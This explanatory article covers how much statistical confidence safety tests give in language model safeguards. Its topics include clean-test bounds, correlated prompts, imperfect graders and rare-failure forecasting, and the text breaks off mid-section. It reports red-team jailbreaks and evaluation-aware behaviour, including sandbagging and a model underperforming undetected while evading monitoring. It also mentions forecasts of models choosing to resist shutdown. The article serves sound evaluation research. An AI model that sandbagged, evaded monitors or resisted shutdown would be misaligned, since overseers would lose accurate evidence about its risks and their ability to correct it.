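# How Much Confidence Safety Testing Can Give in the Safeguards of Language Models

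## Safeguards, safety tests and what a guarantee would mean

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time, after training on large amounts of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to these models. A model that can explain chemistry to a student may also be able to help someone make a weapon, so developers add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. They test the safeguards before release and publish some of the results, usually in a document called a system card. A widely used model receives far more requests than any test can contain, and the most feared failures are rare but have very large consequences. How much a finite test can establish about such failures is partly a statistical question, but it also depends on who sends the requests and whether the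 model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Kinds of safeguard

Refusal training changes the model itself. After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to decline harmful requests. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list this measure in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy. They also list a more ambitious one, removing dangerous knowledge from the model altogether, but regard it as technically out of reach so far. The other safeguards are outside the model. Filters, or classifiers, score a request or an answer for signs of harm and block it if the score is too high. Access restrictions reserve dangerous capabilities for vetted users, and account bans shut out people whose requests keep setting off the monitors.

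The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, distinguishes three kinds of safeguards in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. System safeguards act on an attacker who already has access, access safeguards keep attackers out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working as new attacks appear. Developers usually combine several safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described layers of safeguards for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, including trained refusals, classifiers, and later detection and disruption of abusive users.

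### Kinds of test

The simplest test is a fixed set of harmful prompts. The developer sends each one to the model, and a judge, usually another language model, labels the answers. Two widely cited public sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, contain 520 and 400 prompts. The result is a percentage. For example, on OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score, so developers also measure how often the model refuses innocent requests. Anthropic reported both figures for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and treated longer conversations separately from single requests.

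In human red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a safeguard fail and adapt to what they see. AISI's testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that makes a model answer most harmful requests in a domain. They mainly report how much effort an attack takes. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards against biological misuse requests and more than 7 hours to defeat the other's. By then, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

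Automated red-teaming searches for attacks with a program, often another language model, which can make many more attempts than a person. According to its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI used this method on Astra, together with regression tests that replay a fixed set of jailbreaks from earlier rounds. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that open-ended red-teaming changes the mix of test prompts as it finds new attacks. Success rates from red-teaming and from regression tests are therefore not interchangeable. Safeguards that block most attacks in one prompt set may not be broadly robust, and a high success rate for adaptive attackers does not measure the risk from ordinary users.

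### Why a prompt can pass once and fail later

A language model writes its answer one fragment of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Because of this randomness, the same prompt can produce either a refusal or a harmful answer. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each prompt as having its own probability of a harmful output and computes bounds on that probability.

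If a prompt draws a harmful answer one time in a hundred, a test that sends it once has a 99 percent chance of recording a pass. If a hundred users send the same prompt after release, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one of them receives a harmful answer.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much a model's replies to the same prompt vary. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, twenty times each, once for each combination of four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random draws). A judge model labelled every reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the prompts received more than one label. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely fragment, 5 to 12 percent still did. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and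 to noise in the judge.

These figures probably overstate the danger. A change from refusal to partial help counts as a flip, and much of the instability came from requests for copyrighted text, where 89 percent of prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. The models tested are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to those. But larger models also sample their responses, so one safe response to a prompt is weak evidence that the next will be safe.

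### The four parts of a guarantee

No finite test can guarantee that a language model's safeguards will never fail. Testing can support the claim, at a stated level of confidence, that a defined type of failure occurs at a rate below a given bound under specified conditions.

Deciding which event counts as a failure is harder than it sounds. In Larsen's study of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9 percent of replies complied with the harmful request and another 10.9 percent helped in part. Counting partial help as failure nearly triples the failure rate. The rate also depends on whether evaluators count prompts or responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but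 counted prompts. Users receive individual responses, and nobody can calculate the failure rate per response from the published figures.

The conditions include who sends the requests, in what form, and with which safeguards switched on. AISI's principles recommend that developers name the threat actors and the assumptions in the safety requirement itself. Kaur goes further and treats a failure rate as a joint property of the model, the testing procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model (the attacker and harm under consideration) and the sampling method, rather than of the model alone. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, even when the model stays the same.

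The other two parts are both numbers and are easily confused. Suppose a developer claims that a filter "fails at most once in 10,000 requests, with 95 percent confidence". The 1 in 10,000 is a limit on the filter's failure rate, while the 95 percent describes the statistical method, which would give a bound that holds at least 95 percent of the time if used repeatedly. If the filter faces a million requests a day of the kind covered, the claim allows about 100 failures a day. Raising the confidence to 99.9 percent would not change that number, but it would give the developer better grounds for saying that there are no more failures than that.

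For a given test result, a developer can claim a tighter bound on the failure rate only with less confidence. A filter with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 36.8 percent chance of passing 10,000 independent trials without a failure, so passing such a test supports the 1-in-10,000 bound with only about 63 percent confidence. The developer can claim 95 percent confidence by accepting a looser bound from the same test or by running a longer one. The table is calculated from (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials at failure rate *p*.

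| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 3,340 | 95% |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 2,170 | 99% |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 | 95% |
| about 46,050 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |

### Three sources of failure

This arithmetic assumes that failures occur at a steady rate, and whether they do depends on what causes them. Shah and colleagues group the harms from AI partly by who the adversary is, if there is one. A mistake has no adversary, while in misuse the adversary is the user. In misalignment it is the AI system itself, which knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Failures of safeguards fall into similar groups.

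Some failures occur at random in ordinary use, like faults in a machine. A person asks a question without bad intent, or with bad intent but no skill, and the sampled reply happens to be harmful. If the test requests resemble the real ones, the failure rate in the test predicts the rate in use. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their paper's scope because they expect standard engineering practice, including testing, to work well against them.

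Attackers do not draw prompts at random, so a safeguard that fails on a minute fraction of all possible prompts can still fail nearly every time for someone who has found those prompts. The natural unit to count is therefore the campaign, one complete and independent attempt to defeat the safeguard. Kaur counts a hundred prompts from one expert, each adjusted in light of the last reply, as one trial. Counting them as a hundred trials inflates the evidence a hundredfold. Real attackers may also try for longer than any red team, so Shah and colleagues compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version of them.

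The remaining source is the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that models are increasingly likely to identify some tasks as evaluations and to behave differently in them than in similar tasks after deployment. One worrying form of this is sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In 2025 AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts from its own tests and found no sign of unprompted sandbagging, though models could sandbag when instructed to. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra could also underperform on evaluations without detection when researchers told it to evade monitoring. This result shows that such a model is able to sandbag but is little help in predicting whether it would do so unprompted.

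In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Longer tests do little to reduce this uncertainty, because a model that recognises a test may use one strategy for all its answers. In that case, ten thousand prompts provide an amount of evidence closer to one observation than to ten thousand.

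### What one failure proves

One reproduced failure proves that failure is possible, but no number of clean trials proves that it is impossible. Kaur expresses this difference as a change in odds. Suppose a test checks whether a model can produce some dangerous output under any kind of prompting, and it gives a false alarm one time in a hundred. A reproduced failure then multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the output. If the output is rare, a clean test barely changes those odds, however many prompts it used.

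Clean tests are more informative when the question is how common failures are. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that a system fails at a given rate and that it fails at half that rate. When the higher rate is 1 percent, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of about 14. When it is 1 in 10,000, the same clean run shifts them by less than 3 percent, while a single failure nearly doubles the odds of the worse hypothesis. Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common, which for a test of this size means a higher rate above about 1.3 per thousand. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is odd when the higher rate is large. At 1 percent, about five failures would be expected in 520 prompts, so under Kaur's formula a single failure is also evidence for the safer hypothesis.

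Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, were early to argue that evaluations set lower bounds on what a model can do but never upper bounds (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*). A model that succeeds at a task has the capability, but a failure may only mean that the testers did not ask in the right way, and they have no principled method for knowing whether they did. The paper's main example is a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of one class of software flaw. With better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and 100 percent with several.

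Barnett and Thiergart made a partial exception for misuse. Testers need to find only what human attackers could find, so a test that found no problems could in principle be meaningful evidence of safety if the testers were better than the attackers, for instance because only the testers could retrain the model or use a version without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations at the time fell well short of this, and warned that they "should not be mistaken for guarantees of safety".

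Later work mostly supports the view that tests give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. AISI, drawing on far more testing than the earlier work, acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the ceiling of models' capabilities. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls the lower-bound view commonplace and proves a version of it. In his model, an AI system that can draw every distinction its evaluator can draw is able to answer as a weaker system would without the evaluator noticing. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) that infers the lack of an ability from behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperated with the test. The proof establishes less about actual models than it may seem to, because it assumes that the system can compute whatever reply the imitation requires, which is itself a capability.

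The claim needs amending when it is applied to safeguards instead of capabilities. A capability is what some method could get a model to do, and the best method may be one that nobody has tried. But a test that finds no failures does put an upper limit on the failure rate under stated conditions. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts produce no harmful output, the rate is below 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174, with 95 percent confidence. That limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as those in the test, and it is far too high to be reassuring for catastrophic failures.

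## What a test with no failures proves

The limit of 0.57 percent for 520 prompts without a failure comes from a formula that doctors used long before anyone tested a language model. A surgeon who has done fifty operations without a death and a developer whose filter has blocked every test prompt both want to know how high the risk could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a safeguard fails with probability *p* on each trial, and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the odds in the next. The safeguard gets through one trial without a failure with probability 1 − *p*, through two with probability (1 − *p*)², and through *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find an upper bound with 95 percent confidence, the tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

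(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. At any higher failure rate, the test would have had more than a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand called this the "rule of three" in a 1983 article for doctors, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series included an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper limits on the risk still ranged from 0.4 to 12 percent. The limits were higher for shorter series because they included fewer operations, not necessarily because the surgeons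 were more dangerous. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 trials without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 15 percent, and the exact limit is 14 percent.

For a developer with 10,000 clean trials, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. If a million similar requests then arrive, a failure rate at that bound would produce about 300 failures, but the test results are also consistent with zero failures. The bound shrinks only in proportion to the number of trials, so reducing 300 to 3 takes a million clean trials. These figures assume that the requests resemble the test prompts, but Kaur finds that ordinary user traffic does not resemble the prompts in two popular public test sets.

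### When the test finds some failures

The usual error bar for a percentage does not work when a test has no failures. It extends about two standard errors to each side of the observed rate *r*, with a standard error of √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends error bars of this kind for language model benchmarks with many questions. With no failures, however, *r* and the standard error are both zero, so a clean test of any length would count as proof of perfect safety. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximations also cannot be applied to clinical studies in which nobody has had an adverse event.

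The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this problem by using the exact binomial probabilities. For a test with *x* failures in *n* trials, the upper limit is the failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures would have only a 5 percent chance. With *x* = 0, this is the equation above. For 10,000 trials, one failure gives an upper limit of about 4.7 in 10,000, two failures give 6.3 and five give 10.5. So a clean test is only slightly better evidence of a low failure rate than a test with one failure. The difference matters much more when the question is whether the safeguard can fail at all, because one failure shows that it can.

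Testers can calculate a lower limit in the same way, from the chance of seeing *x* or more failures. A tester who wants both limits normally splits the 5 percent between them, which raises the upper limit after a clean test from 3/*n* to about 3.7/*n*. Kaur calculates a two-sided interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the 4 flagged prompts out of 328 in Anthropic's Claude 2 test, so the highest plausible rate is more than nine times the lowest. Nazeri and colleagues point out that the lower limit is of little use for rare failures, because it stays at zero until a failure appears, which can take an enormous number of samples.

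### Starting from a prior

To give the probability that the failure rate is below some bound, the tester needs a prior, a probability distribution that describes what they believed about the failure rate before the test. A 95 percent confidence bound is calculated without a prior, so it does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent probability of being below the bound. The simplest prior is the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies this prior by (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the probability of the clean test, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. The average of the new distribution is 1/(*n* + 2), which is also the probability that the next trial fails.

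After 10,000 clean trials, this gives 1 in 10,002, or about 100 expected failures in a million requests, compared with 300 from the rule of three. The two numbers are compatible because 100 is an average over all the rates that remain possible, while 300 corresponds to a rate near the top of the range. The Bayesian 95 percent limit is about 3/(*n* + 1), almost the same as the rule of three.

This agreement depends on the uniform prior, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Statisticians use several priors to represent ignorance, and these give very different answers after a clean test. With 167 clean trials, the 95 percent limit ranges from almost zero to 1.8 percent across one common family of these priors. The uniform prior assigns a 50 percent probability to failure rates above one half, which nobody believes about a trained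 safeguard, though it may look like the cautious choice because it gives the highest limit in that family.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using real background knowledge instead. Their example is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, when the old agent caused about 15 in 10,000. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 percent on the new agent's risk. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the limit falls to 0.11 percent and the average estimate to 0.022 percent, about a seventh of the old agent's risk. That is a large drop for so little evidence, since there was a 78 percent chance that 167 patients given the old agent would also have had no serious reactions. The low estimate comes mostly from the shape of the prior, which concentrates its probability very close to zero. A developer could build a similar prior from the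 failure rate of an earlier model, but readers would need to see how much of the final claim came from the prior and how much from the test.

The same paper also shows that a cautious bound on a test's false alarm rate can lead people to underestimate a risk. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false alarm rate gave a 1.8 percent chance that she had the disorder, while the average estimate, based on a prior from medical experts, gave 5.3 percent. Similarly, a developer who used the upper bound on a filter's false alarm rate would underestimate the chance that an alert came from a real attacker.

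### How far a clean test should change the odds

Kaur's paper is a preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research group. It claims no new mathematics, and anyone can check the formulas. Its comparison of two hypotheses about the failure rate rests on a short one. If *p*ᵤ is the elevated rate and *p*ₛ the acceptable one, a clean test multiplies the odds of the worse hypothesis by the likelihood ratio

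[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

For 520 prompts and failure rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should still give the worse one a probability of about 44 percent afterwards. The clean test would be much stronger evidence if failures were common under the worse hypothesis. If the worse rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable rate is half that, a tester needs 458 clean prompts to cut the odds of the worse hypothesis tenfold. If the worse rate is 1 in 10,000 and the acceptable rate is again half that, the tester needs 46,049.

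Kaur also calculates how often false certification would happen, in which a system with an unacceptable failure rate passes without any failures. The test sizes in the first two columns are those of AdvBench and the paper's largest test suite.

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
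| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that fails once in 1,000 requests therefore passes a test of 520 prompts 59 percent of the time. The share of passing models that are unsafe also depends on how many of the models tested are unsafe. If half of all models failed once in 1,000 requests and the other half never failed, about 37 percent of those that passed would be unsafe. If only one in ten failed at that rate, the share would be about 6 percent.

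The paper then audits eight widely used test suites. To keep the chance of false certification below 5 percent, a suite needs 299 prompts if the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, and seven of the eight are large enough. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, a suite needs 2,995 prompts, and none of the eight has that many. Comparing two models is harder. Suppose one model fails on 1 percent of prompts and another fails half as often. A test would need about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The chance would be only 22.6 percent with AdvBench and 18.7 percent with HarmBench.

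The audit's calculations use only each suite's size and failure rates that Kaur assumes. Two of the eight suites, XSTest and SafetyBench, don't test whether models produce harmful answers, because XSTest measures whether they refuse harmless requests and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges both limitations. The calculations still show that suites with hundreds or a few thousand prompts are too small to test for rare failures, however good the prompts are.

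The likelihood ratios also depend heavily on which two failure rates Kaur compares. If 520 prompts produce no failures and the elevated rate is 1 percent, the odds shift by a factor of about 14 with Kaur's acceptable rate of 0.5 percent. The factor is only 1.7 if the acceptable rate is 0.9 percent, and about 186 if the comparison is with a system that never fails. So a statement that a clean test is strong evidence of safety is incomplete unless the tester names both rates.

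The choice of acceptable rate matters much less when failures are rare. The most favourable comparison is with a system that never fails, for which the likelihood ratio equals the probability of false certification. If the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000, 520 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.949, which reduces the odds that the system has that rate by about 5 percent. Choosing a more favourable acceptable rate than Kaur assumes can at most halve the number of prompts required. That cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude, so this part of the conclusion holds whichever acceptable rate is chosen.

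Kaur's claim that some failure rates are too low for any feasible test to assess is weaker, because it assumes a limit of 100,000 prompts. With that limit, a clean test cannot halve the odds that the rate is elevated if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A developer with cheap automated testing might well be able to run more prompts, though making them independent is harder.

### Related prompts and repeated samples

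People who write large test sets often start from a few hundred templates and vary the wording. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the others, so the second version provides less information than the first. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of one household. Their standard correction is the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

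where *m* is the number of prompts in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are. As *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains, ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups. It is 0 if the groups make no difference and 1 if all results within each group are identical. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

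Even weak correlation matters when the groups are large. If the 10,000 clean prompts in the earlier example came from 400 templates with 25 versions each, and ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 10,000 prompts then give only as much information as about 2,940 independent ones. The bound rises from 3 to about 10 in 10,000, and the possible failures in a million requests rise from 300 to about 1,000.

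Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which every group has its own failure rate. For the same 400 templates and ρ, that model gives a bound of about 6 in 10,000. Both methods move the bound in the same direction, but by different amounts.

Measured values of ρ for safety tests are scarce, but other evaluations of language models show how widely it can vary. Miller compared standard errors with and without the correction on Anthropic's models. For a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times the naive one, a design effect of about nine. For another reading test, the difference was only 10 percent. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and an extreme ρ of about 0.9, so its thousands of questions give only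 as much information as about 130 independent ones.

Testers estimate ρ from the way failures cluster, so when a test has no failures, the estimate has to come from another test or from an assumption. A developer who does not want to assume anything about ρ can count templates instead of prompts. With 400 independently chosen templates and no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/400, or 75 in 10,000. This bound holds for any degree of correlation within templates, but it is 25 times higher than the original one. Readers of published results usually cannot make either correction. In a preliminary review of nine disclosures from developers of leading models, Kaur found that none reported how the results depended on one another.

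Sampling several answers to each prompt creates the same kind of dependence. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 responses at 20 per prompt. With a ρ of 0.258, they gave only as much information as 407 independent responses. The repeats were still useful, since one response per prompt would have given only about 120.

Miller explains why by separating two sources of uncertainty. Repeated sampling reduces the uncertainty from the randomness of each answer, but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where questions are spread evenly from certain failure to certain success, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and even unlimited repeats could not cut it by more than two thirds. Repeats are still the only way to find out whether a particular dangerous prompt sometimes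 gets through, and Larsen's results suggest that such prompts are common for small models. But new prompts are better than more answers to old ones for estimating the overall failure rate with a fixed number of responses.

### Graders that miss failures

A program usually decides which answers are harmful, because a test can produce tens of thousands of them, too many to read by hand. If this grader detects only a share *s* of the failures, a test of *n* answers in which it finds none limits *s* × *p*, where *p* is the true failure rate. The upper limit on *p* is then 3/(*sn*) instead of 3/*n*, so a grader that misses half of the failures doubles the limit.

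In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight graders on the same answers from two small open models under attack. One of the researchers had labelled 1,040 of the answers by hand and judged 48 harmful. The table shows results for four of the graders. The last column applies their miss rates to the example of 10,000 independent clean trials.

| Grader | Failures missed, of 48 | Answers wrongly flagged | Bound after 10,000 clean trials |
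|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 3.2 in 10,000 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 3.5 in 10,000 |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 5.3 in 10,000 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 11.1 in 10,000 |

These miss rates do not transfer directly to other tests, because they come from 48 answers and one person's judgment, and the misses were concentrated in certain subjects. For instance, 23 of the 35 failures that OpenAI Moderation missed were answers to requests for misinformation, for which it has no category. OpenAI Moderation might do better on a test about weapons. A grader that does well on average could also still miss the most important kind of failure.

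Some graders miss few unsafe answers. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safeguard for models that process audio, checked its grader against human labels on 500 answers. People judged 186 of them unsafe, and the grader missed 3 of those, or 1.6 percent. The paper reports a rate of 0.6 percent because it divides the 3 misses by all 500 answers, but how much a test with no failures proves depends on the share of unsafe answers that the grader misses.

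Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, report that automated graders perform much worse when models are under attack, with average accuracy only slightly better than chance. They had people check 6,642 answers that one grader had marked as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22 percent, although the text swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement. Many of the successes reported in comparisons of attacks may therefore be false alarms. In a test with no failures, the grader has flagged nothing, so false alarms matter less and the accuracy figures matter more. Those figures describe four other graders, which the researchers compared with human labels on a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers, so every harmful answer these graders missed lowered their accuracy. The number of harmful answers the first grader missed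 is unknown, because the labellers saw only answers it had flagged. A developer who sends only flagged answers to human reviewers likewise can't learn from them what the grader missed.

Asking one grader to judge each answer several times helps only partly, because a model that misreads an answer once is likely to misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore applies the design effect to repeated judgments by the same model. With a ρ of 0.5, five judgments would be worth fewer than two independent ones. A better check is to run the whole procedure on a positive control, a system known to be unsafe, and measure how many of its failures the procedure catches. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect the problem.

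### Restarting the count and choosing the analysis

The 95 percent confidence also depends on what the tester would have done if the results had been different. The tester can stop at any point and the bound of 3/*n* is still valid, provided that the count begins with the first trial and the tester claims a bound only while there have been no failures. For any true failure rate, the claim becomes false only after so many trials without a failure that a system with that rate had less than a 5 percent chance of getting that far.

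The calculation no longer holds when testers leave failures out of the count. A filter that fails once in 1,000 requests has about a 5 percent chance of handling 2,995 independent prompts without a failure. If a developer runs ten such tests on fresh prompts and reports only the best one, the chance of at least one clean test is 40 percent. If the tester restarts the count after every failure, the filter will eventually produce 2,995 clean results in a row, after about 19,000 prompts on average. Developers have good reason to restart the count after repairing the safeguard, because the repaired version is a different system. But if the repair only blocks the prompt that failed, the failure rate may have barely changed, and the earlier failures are still relevant evidence.

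Choosing the analysis after seeing the results has a similar effect. In the study by Wan and colleagues, one grader scored answers from 1 to 5. Counting a score of 3 or more as harmful gave a failure rate of 4.6 percent, while counting only a score of 5 gave 1.3 percent. Other papers have used the stricter cutoff, so a developer could defend either choice after seeing which one looked better. Testing many categories also makes an error more likely. If a developer publishes separate 95 percent bounds for 20 independent kinds of harm, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can be as high as 64 percent.

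Kaur recommends that developers register the harm categories, target failure rates, sampling method and decision rule before the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which proposes a protocol for evaluating AI systems, gives a small example. It set a tolerance of 20 percent in advance for how often its evaluator could wrongly accept a signal, and then observed no errors across 20 components. The exact upper limit on the error rate is 13.9 percent, so the evaluator passed. Dividing the same data more finely gave no errors in 54 cases and reduced the upper limit to 5.4 percent, but the paper treats that figure as descriptive and bases its verdict on the 20 components.

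## Estimating failure rates too low to observe

With direct sampling, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in a million. Published tests are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked its o1 model for deceptive answers on 100,000 synthetic prompts. If the true rate is 1 in a million, a test of that size has about a 90 percent chance of finding no failures.

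Several methods try to estimate such rates from only hundreds or thousands of answers. Most use the probabilities that the model assigned to its text, which contain more information than a pass or fail label. All assume some regular relation between failures that are common enough to observe and failures that are not. These methods estimate the rate itself, whereas a test that finds no failures gives only an upper limit, but the estimate can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.

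### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, asked what a small test implies about a much larger set of prompts from the same source. They use each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If the 1,000 prompts in a test are ranked by this probability and the values rise steeply near the top, a larger set probably contains some prompts with much higher values.

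The method uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds. According to extreme-value theory, the statistics of record events such as floods, the upper tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume that a transformed elicitation probability, −ln(−ln *p*), has the shape known as Gumbel. This leads to

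−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

They find *C* and *k* by fitting a straight line to the ten points on suitable logarithmic scales.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, 1 in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (10⁻⁶), and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the formula it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The formula therefore predicts an elicitation probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000.

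For the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the results for tens or hundreds of thousands. To save computing time, they mostly defined failure as the model producing one fixed harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, because a single run of the model gives the exact probability of a fixed text. The table shows the typical factor by which the forecasts were off, converted from the paper's average errors on a logarithmic scale. The baseline fits a bell curve to the transformed values of all the test prompts instead of fitting a line to the worst ten.

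| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | 50 | 250 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 to 7 | 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one answer per prompt | 20 | 320 |

The factor of 50 seems to come from a minority of very poor forecasts. For the highest elicitation probability, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this percentage and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so the largest misses must mostly have involved very small probabilities. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, but only 34 percent of these forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for the baseline.

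In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled 100 or 500 full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The typical error fell to a factor of about 1.5, but samples of that size cannot measure elicitation probabilities far below 1 in 500, so this result applies to much more common failures. In another experiment, the researchers used no hostile prompts. They varied the standing instructions that a company gives a model and forecast how often the model would choose multiple-choice answers such as resisting a shutdown. When no instruction in the test had raised that probability above one half, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average.

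The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who adapt to refusals would break this assumption. Their experiments extrapolate by at most about three orders of magnitude, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion in use would take six. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue that far. However, the line depends on ten points from one test, and an error in its slope matters more the further the tester extends it.

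### Sampling failures more often than they occur

Measuring the elicitation probability of a single prompt can also take too many samples. Importance sampling, a standard technique for rare events, draws answers from a different model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model gives answer *x* and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered model gives it, the estimate from *k* answers is

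(1/*k*) × Σ *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 for any other answer, and the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the weight of the answer.

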